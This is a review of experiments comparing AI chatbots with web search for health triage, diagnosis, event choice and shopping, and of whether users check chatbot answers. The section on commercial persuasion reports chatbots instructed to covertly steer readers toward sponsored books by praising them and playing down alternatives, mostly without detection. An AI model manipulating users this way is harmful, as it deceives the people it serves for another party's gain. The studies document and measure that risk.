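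Users may be able to improve on a tool's answers. In the same test, Copilot scored 58.2% when the researchers pasted in the tasks, while the people who used it two months later scored 68.2%. They may have asked better questions, tried again after a poor answer or opened the linked pages. But the researchers ran each task only three times, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot in the meantime.

Google launched AI Overviews in Australia just before the experiment began, so Simmich and colleagues told the Google group to search in a private browser window, where these AI summaries didn't appear at the time. The researchers couldn't check whether everyone did. If some people saw the summaries, the experiment partly compared one AI tool with another.

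Khodakov's comparison of Grok 4.3 and DuckDuckGo suggests that a newer model's appeal still depends on how a person likes to search. People who usually stop at the first good enough option were much more satisfied with Grok than with DuckDuckGo. Among people who usually search extensively before deciding, the difference disappeared. If people also choose their tools according to these preferences, those who use LLM-based search will tend to be the ones least inclined to look for a second source.

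## Do people make better health decisions with a chatbot?

In the Queensland experiment, people using Copilot to navigate health services mostly had to find facts. Someone with a bad headache has a harder task, because they must describe it well enough to get useful advice and then decide what to do. In a randomised experiment with 1,298 people, those using a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those using their normal sources, mostly internet search. But the chatbot users were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

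*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

### How the experiment worked

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they gave adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each, written as if the reader were the patient. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

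Participants first chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right choice. Participants then named every medical condition they thought relevant. Four other doctors had separately listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them. Choosing a level of care measures decision accuracy, while naming conditions is closer to a test of whether people understood what might be wrong.

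Three groups had to use a chatbot at least once per scenario. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth group, the control, used whatever they would normally use at home. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each group.

### Where the correct information got lost

The researchers also gave the models the complete scenarios and had them answer both questions without a user.

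| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

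On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with users. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. So even when the model had mentioned one, at most about half of the final answers included one.

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than chatbot users, so if 34.5% of chatbot users' answers named one (odds of 0.53), the control group's odds were 0.93, or a share of about 48%. The actual share can't have been much higher than that. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, reports it as more than 40%. The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities, which doctors call red flags.

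The groups showed no such gap in their choice of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. The control group differed from each chatbot group by less than two points, so its accuracy was between about 42% and 44%. With 600 answers per group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of five or six points in either direction.

So the control group understood the scenarios better but didn't make better decisions. This may be because people can recognise that symptoms are serious without knowing their cause. Someone with sudden chest pain may go to hospital whether they suspect their heart or their lungs.

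In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Payne, a GP, warns that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous" because it may fail to recognise an emergency. The experiment partly supports this warning, since chatbot users tended to choose less urgent care than they needed, but so did the control group. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group on average, though Bean and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The results therefore give no reason to think that people would have been safer with a search engine.

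### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the user never gave the model all the information it needed.

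Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no rather than a list of possible causes. One user held back information so they could later check the model's suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote mostly about that. One model gave a British user part of a US phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

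In one alarming example, GPT-4o gave different advice to two people who described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Both reported a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room.

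Only the first message described the textbook sign of this kind of bleeding, a sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life. A good doctor reading the second message would have asked how quickly the pain started. But the second message still described an emergency, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention even if it came on slowly.

When a model suggested the right condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

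### Why this differs from the car experiment

On the hard car pair, people followed answers that were often wrong. In the medical experiment, the models usually mentioned something correct, but users often left it out of their answers. If users had copied every condition the model named, they would have given a correct answer about 69% of the time, twice as often as they did. That figure is high partly because the scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions. But overreliance still can't explain most of the wrong answers about conditions.

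Copying and pasting misled many car buyers, but pasting in a full medical scenario would have given the model all the necessary information. Real patients have no such text to paste, so the users who described the symptoms in their own words provide a more realistic test.

If everyone followed the model's advice, the model would need to choose the right care only about 43% of the time to match the control group, according to the break-even formula. The models averaged 56.3% on complete scenarios, above that threshold, but users didn't give them complete scenarios and didn't always follow their advice. Bean and colleagues traced only the named conditions through the conversations, so we can't tell how much each problem contributed to the wrong choices of care.

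Developers sometimes try to save money by testing medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are LLMs playing the part of a user. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Real users varied much more, and the simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a scenario did not predict how well real users would do.

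### How far the result can be trusted

#### The comparison wasn't with search alone

In a survey afterwards, most people in the control group said they had used a search engine or gone straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site in Britain. Others relied on what they already knew. The experiment therefore compares chatbots with people's normal habits. This is useful for deciding whether to switch to a chatbot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of search.

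People's existing knowledge may have helped them a lot, because the scenarios described common conditions. No group had to answer without help, so it isn't clear how much searching added. Searching did help in *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, where Google raised the share of correct diagnoses by Japanese students from 63.6% to 76.2%. But medical students know which terms to search for and how to read the results.

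The control group also had the advantage of choosing familiar sources, while the other groups had to use a chatbot even if they weren't used to one. An NHS page lists the warning signs of a condition, so a reader can compare them with the scenario, whereas chatbot users had to guess which symptoms to mention. This could explain why the control group named more relevant conditions, although the researchers didn't test it.

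#### Written cases aren't symptoms

Participants read about someone else's illness for a flat payment of £2.25. They weren't in pain or frightened and, like the car buyers, had little reason to double-check. They also couldn't answer the chatbot's questions about anything the scenario left out, whereas a real patient can say whether it hurts to bend their neck. This could make chatbots, especially ones that ask good questions, look less useful than they are. On the other hand, the scenarios had already put the symptoms into words, which many patients struggle to do.

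There is little evidence about what patients do outside experiments. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

Uneven dropout, a weakness of the car experiment, is unlikely to explain these results. Only 101 people dropped out after starting a task, spread fairly evenly over the four groups (26, 30, 25 and 20).

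### Do newer models fix the problem?

All three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what LLMs can do. More medical knowledge would hardly have helped people name conditions, since the models already did so 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model would help more if it got the missing details from users and made its main recommendation clearer. Better medical judgement could have helped more with choosing care, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

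Chatbots can get missing details from users by asking for them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks about a person's situation before it gives a full answer. In a randomised study, people rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. This suggests that users will accept the questions, but the ratings don't measure whether they would choose the right care.

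#### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of a newer tool used written cases rather than users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

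The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, when the patients should have gone to hospital immediately. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that people could manage at home, though it never recommended the emergency department for these cases.

The 52% comes from only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health was wrong in 28 of 32 responses about the asthma attack and five of 32 about ketoacidosis. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, it made no such errors. So the test found a serious failure on one kind of asthma attack, but it doesn't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

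The format of the test may also have caused some of the errors. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave an asthma case to five other models, including GPT-5.2, and asked for an answer either as one of the four letters or in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were always right in both formats.

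This reply has weaknesses too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health, and they used LLMs both to write the cases and to grade the free-text answers. When they used the prompts from the original test, GPT-5.2 got both emergencies right in all 16 versions even though it had to pick a letter, but Claude Opus 4.6 got the asthma attack right in only seven. Loosening the format of those prompts made some models perform better and others worse. The format matters, but its effect depends on the model and the case, so the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have done well in an ordinary conversation.

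The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect more errors, because people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think a conversation would often bring out the missing information. The conversations that Bean and colleagues read give each side some support, at least for 2024 models. Of the 30 users, 16 began with an incomplete description, and seven of those later added to it.

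#### Newer models can be too cautious

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases that real people had described online. Each model classified every case ten times as needing emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The most accurate was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, at 74%, and later models were no better overall.

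GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right in only 52% of 450 attempts. Of its 217 errors, 216 recommended more urgent care than necessary. Since only 130 attempts involved self-care cases, at least 86 of those errors must have recommended emergency care for cases that only needed a doctor's appointment. A tool that always recommended seeing a doctor within the next week or so would have scored 67%, because 30 of the 45 cases needed that, but it would have missed every emergency. The test included only two emergencies, too few to show much about how often the models would miss one.

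Better scores on medical exams therefore don't guarantee better advice about where to go for care. But Kopka et al. and Ramaswamy et al. both tested the models without human users, so their results can't show whether people using a 2026 chatbot would now do better than people using search.

### Why medical students did much better with ChatGPT

People with medical training can benefit much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Germany where 68 students tried to diagnose three patients with diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. Students with access to GPT-4o gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

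The control group could use any source except LLMs. Nearly all the students in the experiment used Google, and 62% used Amboss, a medical reference website, so the control group represents traditional search well. But the ChatGPT group had the same sources. They answered each case without ChatGPT, then consulted it and answered again. They took 505 seconds, compared with 287 for the control group. The experiment therefore compares search alone with search plus ChatGPT, a second attempt and 76% more time.

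Extra time is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the benefit depended so heavily on whether ChatGPT was right.

| Correct diagnosis | ChatGPT plus other sources | Other sources only |
|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 85% | 0% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 53% | 56% |
| Lupus | 94% | 41% |
| All three | 77% | 32% |

The lupus figures are the totals minus the other two cases. No one in the control group identified granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. ChatGPT's first suggestion was right in 67 of the 68 conversations about that case or lupus.

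ChatGPT diagnosed the rheumatoid arthritis case correctly only 18% of the time. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had been ill for four months, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 had the right diagnosis before consulting it and only 18 did afterwards. The number who chose juvenile arthritis rose from one to 13.

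Some students caught the mistake, including two who asked ChatGPT about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and then kept their original diagnosis. Students ended up with the right diagnosis in 65 of the 73 cases where ChatGPT's first suggestion was right (an uptake rate of 89%) and in 14 of the 29 where it was wrong (a recovery rate of 48%). The recovery rate is high partly because most students already had a correct answer to return to.

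The results probably differ from those of the experiment with the general public for several reasons. Roemer and colleagues gave students a standard prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and made them try again if they left anything out. ChatGPT therefore always had the full description, which fixed the first problem that Bean and colleagues found. The students also knew enough medicine to judge its suggestions, and two of the three diseases were hard to identify with Google. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell which difference mattered most. If it was the complete descriptions, a chatbot that asked for the same details could help ordinary users a lot.

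In the control group, more confident students were more often right. After using ChatGPT, students were more confident, but their confidence was no longer clearly related to whether they were right.

### Do doctors decide better with AI?

Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that compared doctors using AI with doctors using conventional resources. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. But the doctors with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone, which suggests that doctors, too, fail to use some of its correct advice.

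In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions unaided, then saw answers from an LLM that had searched medical guidelines and textbooks, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. They switched to the LLM's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own 65% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. They were therefore much better than the general public at telling good advice from bad. But nobody in the study used a search engine for comparison, so it doesn't show that the LLM was the better source.

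Better decisions on a test also may not make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but have less training than doctors, to use electronic medical records with or without help from an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the LLM and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect.

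## What if the choice has no single right answer?

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But there is no single right answer when someone chooses a concert for Friday night. Researchers can still test whether a tool leads people to choices they like better. They assign people to tools at random, so the groups have similar tastes on average. If one group values its choices more, it has probably found better ones. In the main experiment of this kind, people who could use both filters and a chat interface valued their choices more than people who could only chat.

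### Putting a price on a preference

People lose nothing by exaggerating how much they like something. Economists therefore often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which gives people a reason to be honest. As *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines it, each person states what an item is worth to them, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys the item at that price. Otherwise, they don't buy it.

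Suppose a ticket is worth $30 to someone. If they say $40 and the price drawn is $36, they have to pay $36 for something worth $30 to them. If they say $20 and the price drawn is $24, they miss the chance to get a $30 ticket for $24. Saying $30 avoids both mistakes. They can't gain by overstating or understating the value, because the amount they state decides only whether they buy, not what they pay.

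Many people don't work out which price would earn them the most. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people a virtual object and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The object was worth either 60 or 30 units of experimental money, which people received if they kept it. Only 13% of people with the 60-unit object and 5% of people with the 30-unit object named the most profitable price. On average, people asked for too much: 73 units for the 60-unit object and 54 for the 30-unit object. The difference between these averages was 19 units, while the true difference was 30, so the method may show which of two groups values its choices more without showing how much more.

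People also have to know what the item is worth to them. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* shows that the method can work poorly when working this out takes too much effort. Someone who has barely read about a concert may honestly name a price that they would change after hearing the band.

### Searching for a night out

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend, from about 4,000 on sale in New York City. The results cover 362 people, each randomly assigned to one of three tools. The first had menus for the date and type of event, plus a search box that looked for the exact text typed. The second was a chat interface that took requests in ordinary language and replied with a sentence or two and a list of events. The third offered both. The menus copied those on ticket sites such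 as Ticketmaster, so this experiment compares chat with a shop's own menus rather than a list of web links.

All three tools used the same catalogue of events. The chat tool fetched matching events before the model replied, and the software discarded any event that the model made up. The researchers ran 1,000 test queries on each of two versions of the catalogue. The filters always found the right event, and the chat tool found it 97% of the time with one version and 98% with the other, so invented facts could have had almost no effect on the results.

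After choosing an event, participants chose between a ticket and each of a series of cash amounts, from $0 to $50 in steps of $5. One participant in 20 received what they had chosen for one randomly drawn amount. This is a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method that people find easier to understand. Someone who values a ticket at $27 should prefer the ticket to $25 but prefer $30 to the ticket, and their valuation is counted as $27.50 in the average. For people who preferred the ticket to every amount, it is counted as $52.50.

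| | Filters | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valuation of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Search time (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events listed | 49% | 63% | 53% |

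The $5.47 difference in valuation between chat and both tools together is statistically significant (p = 0.024). The $2.96 difference between chat and filters isn't (p = 0.232), although Allu and Kagan describe chat as the worst of the three. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between chat and filters runs from about $11 lower with chat to $3 higher, so chat alone may have led people to much worse choices than filters, or to slightly better ones.

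Other measures showed more clearly that chat was worse than filters. People using chat took 30% longer, were less satisfied with the event they chose (p = 0.014), and rated the search itself about 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied and slower than people with both tools, but the difference in time was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

Adding a chat box to the filters didn't significantly help or hurt on any of these measures. That isn't surprising, since 51% of the people given both tools used only the filters.

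In most earlier experiments, people were faster with AI because it saved them from reading web pages. In this experiment, there were no pages to read, and the filters returned results instantly. Chat users spent an average of 40 seconds waiting for replies and roughly another 33 seconds typing.

### Why a blank box can narrow the search

Allu and Kagan propose two explanations for the weak results with chat. The first, which they call an "echo chamber", is that people search only for what they already have in mind. A menu shows users that the catalogue contains music, sports, and arts and theatre, but an empty chat box doesn't. Chat users typically searched only one of these three types, and they asked more often for things the catalogue didn't contain. One person asked for "food related events", a category the menu doesn't list.

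Part of that difference comes from how the researchers counted. If someone using filters scans the music listings for Taylor Swift and doesn't find her, that failed search isn't recorded, while a chat user has to type her name. Trying another type of event also takes one click with a menu but a new message in chat.

The second explanation is "prompting fatigue". Chat users spent 37% of their session typing and waiting, compared with 3% for people using filters, and they more often picked one of the first ten events listed. Allu and Kagan suggest that chat users had less patience left to look through the results. The chat tool ordered events by how closely they matched the request, not by how good they were. For a request like "something fun this weekend", the first ten events are close to arbitrary, and a better one may be further down the list.

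But the experiment didn't measure fatigue, and people didn't spend significantly less time looking at results with chat than with filters (141 seconds compared with 161). People using chat may also have had a good reason to stay near the top, because the first ten results were the closest matches to what they had asked for. With filters, the first ten were the earliest events.

People were randomly assigned to an interface, so the differences in how they searched can be attributed to it: the chat interface caused them to search fewer types of event and spend more of their time typing and waiting. The links between these habits and lower valuations are only correlations. Valuations were about $2.05 higher for each extra type of event searched, $1.34 lower for each search for something missing, and $4.21 higher when people chose from beyond the first ten. Keen theatregoers, for example, might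 both explore more and value their tickets more.

Even if all three links were causal and didn't overlap, they would explain only about $2.60 of the $5.47 difference between chat and both tools together, so the rest must come from something else or from chance.

### Knowing what you want

The disadvantage of chat appeared only among the 35% of participants who said they started with no particular event in mind. They valued their choices about $16 less with chat than with filters, and $21 less than with both tools together. Among people who had a specific event in mind, valuations didn't differ significantly between the tools. This fits both explanations, because someone who wants to see *Hamilton* doesn't need a menu to think of it, and a search for the name puts it near the top of the list.

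These results do not establish that chat served these people equally well. They were 18% of the sample, about 65 people across three tools, so the experiment could have missed a large difference in either direction. They also rated both their chosen event and the search about one point lower with chat than with filters. Participants described their aims after searching, so a frustrating search may have affected what they remembered wanting.

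Spatharioti and colleagues had expected the opposite, that LLM-based search would help most when people are still working out what they want. Allu and Kagan had also predicted that people would value their choices more with chat than with filters. Their experiment is evidence against this prediction for a chat tool that only searches a catalogue, but it is a weak test of how much an LLM can help someone who is undecided.

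The chat tool had each event's name, time, place and genre, but no reviews or descriptions of what the evening would be like. The researchers instructed it to keep replies to a sentence or two, not to describe individual events, and never to mention prices. It couldn't explain why one comedy show might suit a first date better than another. If someone asked for "fun things", it was supposed to reply with a question, which meant more typing and waiting. A general assistant that suggested five very different evenings and gave reasons for each might avoid much of the problem.

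A chatbot can also help after the search has turned up the options. Allu and Kagan describe an experiment by Lin, Shi and Sun (2025) on an Amazon-style shopping site, where the chatbot summarised and compared product descriptions instead of searching for products. LLMs did this kind of reading and comparing well on the routine car pairs, and shoppers can still use the site's ordinary listings to see what is for sale.

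#### Why newer models made no difference

Allu and Kagan randomly gave chat users one of three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini (a small model from April 2025) or the newer GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Valuations, search times and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the models. The researchers conclude that companies needn't pay for the most advanced models.

However, the three models only selected from events that had already been fetched and worded the short reply. GPT-5.2 turned every participant's messages into search queries, and the same software fetched the events. With about 50 people per model, the estimates were also imprecise. People using GPT-5.4 could have valued their choices anywhere from $16 less to $5 more than people using GPT-4.1-mini. The results suggest that better wording doesn't help much, but they don't show what would happen if a more capable model planned the search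 or showed people parts of the catalogue they hadn't thought of.

### When the chatbot has something to sell

There was no reason for Allu and Kagan's chat tool to favor one event over another, but a shop might have reason to make its chatbot favor certain products. When no answer is wrong, shoppers can't detect this bias by checking facts.

Chatbots can lead people to spend more even when the chatbots haven't been instructed to promote expensive items. In Zac and Gal's *The price of advice*, 265 people had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to promote more expensive items. People with a chatbot spent more, and those with the instructed version spent over €1 more on average. The chatbots tended to recommend well-known brands, while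 Amazon's own search favoured best sellers.

Zac and Gal conclude that paying more didn't get people better products, because the products' Amazon ratings were about the same in every group. But ratings reflect other buyers' opinions, not the participants' own. Someone who paid €2 more for a T-shirt may have valued it €3 more, or no more at all. A valuation like the one in the events experiment would have helped distinguish these cases.

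Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested steering more directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. The sponsored books should therefore have suited readers no better than the rest, so about 20% of people would have picked one if nothing had steered them.

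| Tool | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Switching from search to chat made no significant difference when both tools listed sponsored books first. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. No search group saw persuasive descriptions of the sponsored books, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect a well-written advertisement could achieve without conversation.

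The chatbots praised the sponsored books but also played down the others, with caveats or flat descriptions. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in the conversations where the chatbots did this most. This is again a correlation, because the chatbots varied what they wrote in response to each reader.

Few people noticed the bias. It was reported by only 22.3% of those with the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those with the subtle one. In an earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant promoted one of two products in an imaginary purchase. An estimated 36% of people would have switched products if it had promoted the other one. Most people in that experiment noticed the steering, but 39% did not.

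The "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the persuasion, but the data don't rule out a drop of up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between search and chat.

It isn't clear that the persuaded readers ended up with worse books. When the researchers offered everyone $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues think this shows the chatbots created genuine interest. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred a dollar. They seem to have cared little about which book they got, which would make them easy to persuade. People choosing a holiday or a sofa might be harder to persuade.

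The chatbot's praise could also have raised how much people valued a book without making it suit them any better. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and barely changed in the search group. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, but they hadn't yet read it to find out whether it suited them.

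## Do links and ordinary search alongside the AI answer protect users?

In most of the experiments, people had either an AI tool or a list of links. At home they usually have both, so they could find a mistake in the AI's answer in a minute or two. In the most direct test of whether people do this, they got roughly 70% of questions right when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong, even though a search button was just below its answer.

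### An experiment with a chatbot and a search button

Yazan and colleagues, who wrote the misleading questions about mirrors and plant diversity described earlier, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Participants saw the options below an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which had searched the web and linked to its sources. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong answer to every question. Each participant saw about three right answers and three wrong ones, in a random pattern, and didn't know that the researchers had planted errors.

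Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or press a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary. They could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. They received an hourly rate and could earn another 10 pence per question for accuracy.

The planted errors were plausible because the researchers took them from real search results, choosing the most common misleading answer for each question. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which did have the most but is a French territory, not a country. The right answer at the time was Suriname.

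Yazan and colleagues had planned to use existing questions that two AI search tools had both answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. They kept one question and wrote the other five. The experiment can therefore show what people do with a wrong answer, but not how often they would get one.

### Accuracy still depended on the chatbot

People chose correctly 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% of the time when it was wrong, which means their odds of choosing correctly were almost eight times higher when it was right. These percentages are estimates for a typical question from the researchers' statistical model, so the averages over all six questions may differ somewhat. Guessing among the four options would give the correct answer 25% of the time, so people who saw a wrong answer did about as well as if they had guessed, even though they could check it on the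 web.

Many people also missed a correct answer that was on their screen. On the hard car pair, everyone who got correct information used it, but here only about 70% did. More sources give people more chances to catch an error, but also to find a page that leads them to abandon a right answer.

People who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer didn't always find the right one. The same kind of estimate suggests about 35% of people followed the chatbot when it was wrong. If only 23% chose correctly, a large share must have picked one of the other two wrong options, which the researchers had also taken from misleading search results.

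Everyone in the experiment saw the chatbot's answer, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with search alone. If people using only links had got 50% of these questions right, the chatbot would have needed to be right 57% of the time for people using both to match them. If people using only links had got 60% right, the chatbot would have needed to be right 79% of the time.

A 2024 experiment by Kim and others included a group without AI. As Yazan and colleagues describe it, people answered medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Among those with an AI tool, web searches reduced blind agreement with it and improved accuracy. But people with the tool checked less, and overall they were less accurate than people without it. Because that experiment relied on participants to report whether they had looked anything up, Yazan and colleagues tracked the pages in their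 own study instead.

### Some people always check and others never do

Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary page for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions but not others. An ordinary page here means any page other than a chatbot or an AI summary. Nearly all the variation in whether people opened one came from differences between people rather than between questions.

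Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened an ordinary page (p = 0.92). They were somewhat more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but that impression poorly predicted whether the answer was wrong.

People seem to think they check more selectively than this. In written comments, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. That is about twice the number who opened ordinary pages for some questions but not others. The comments could all be accurate, since a person might doubt all six answers or check with another chatbot, but the page records are better evidence of what people did.

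Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answer. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to, or roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers. People who wanted to check mostly searched for themselves. That may have been sensible, because a page the chatbot didn't choose is a more independent check, but the links therefore did almost nothing to protect people in this experiment.

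People may also have checked only briefly. The median was one ordinary page per question, and that count appears to include Google's results page, so many people may have read only the extracts in the results.

Trust in chatbots was the clearest predictor of not checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary pages and more likely to ask further questions of the same chatbot, which may repeat its mistake. Some of this connection could come from checking reducing trust, although Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people already had before the study. They measured it after the six questions, when people who checked had probably seen the chatbot contradicted several times.

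#### How typical these people were

These participants probably checked more than most people do. They knew an extension was recording the pages they opened, and every question came with a button for checking. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual in other ways too.

The researchers also removed 32 people to improve data quality. One of their rules excluded anyone who chose the chatbot's answer all six times and finished in under five minutes. These people may not have been paying attention, but they may also have been using the chatbot as they would at home. If so, removing them makes overreliance look less common than it was.

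### Why ordinary pages didn't seem to help

People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, were more accurate overall, but people who visited more ordinary web pages were not. The table shows how these and other factors were related to accuracy when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong.

| | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
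| More visits to other AI sources | More accurate | No clear difference |
| More visits to ordinary pages | No clear difference | No clear difference |
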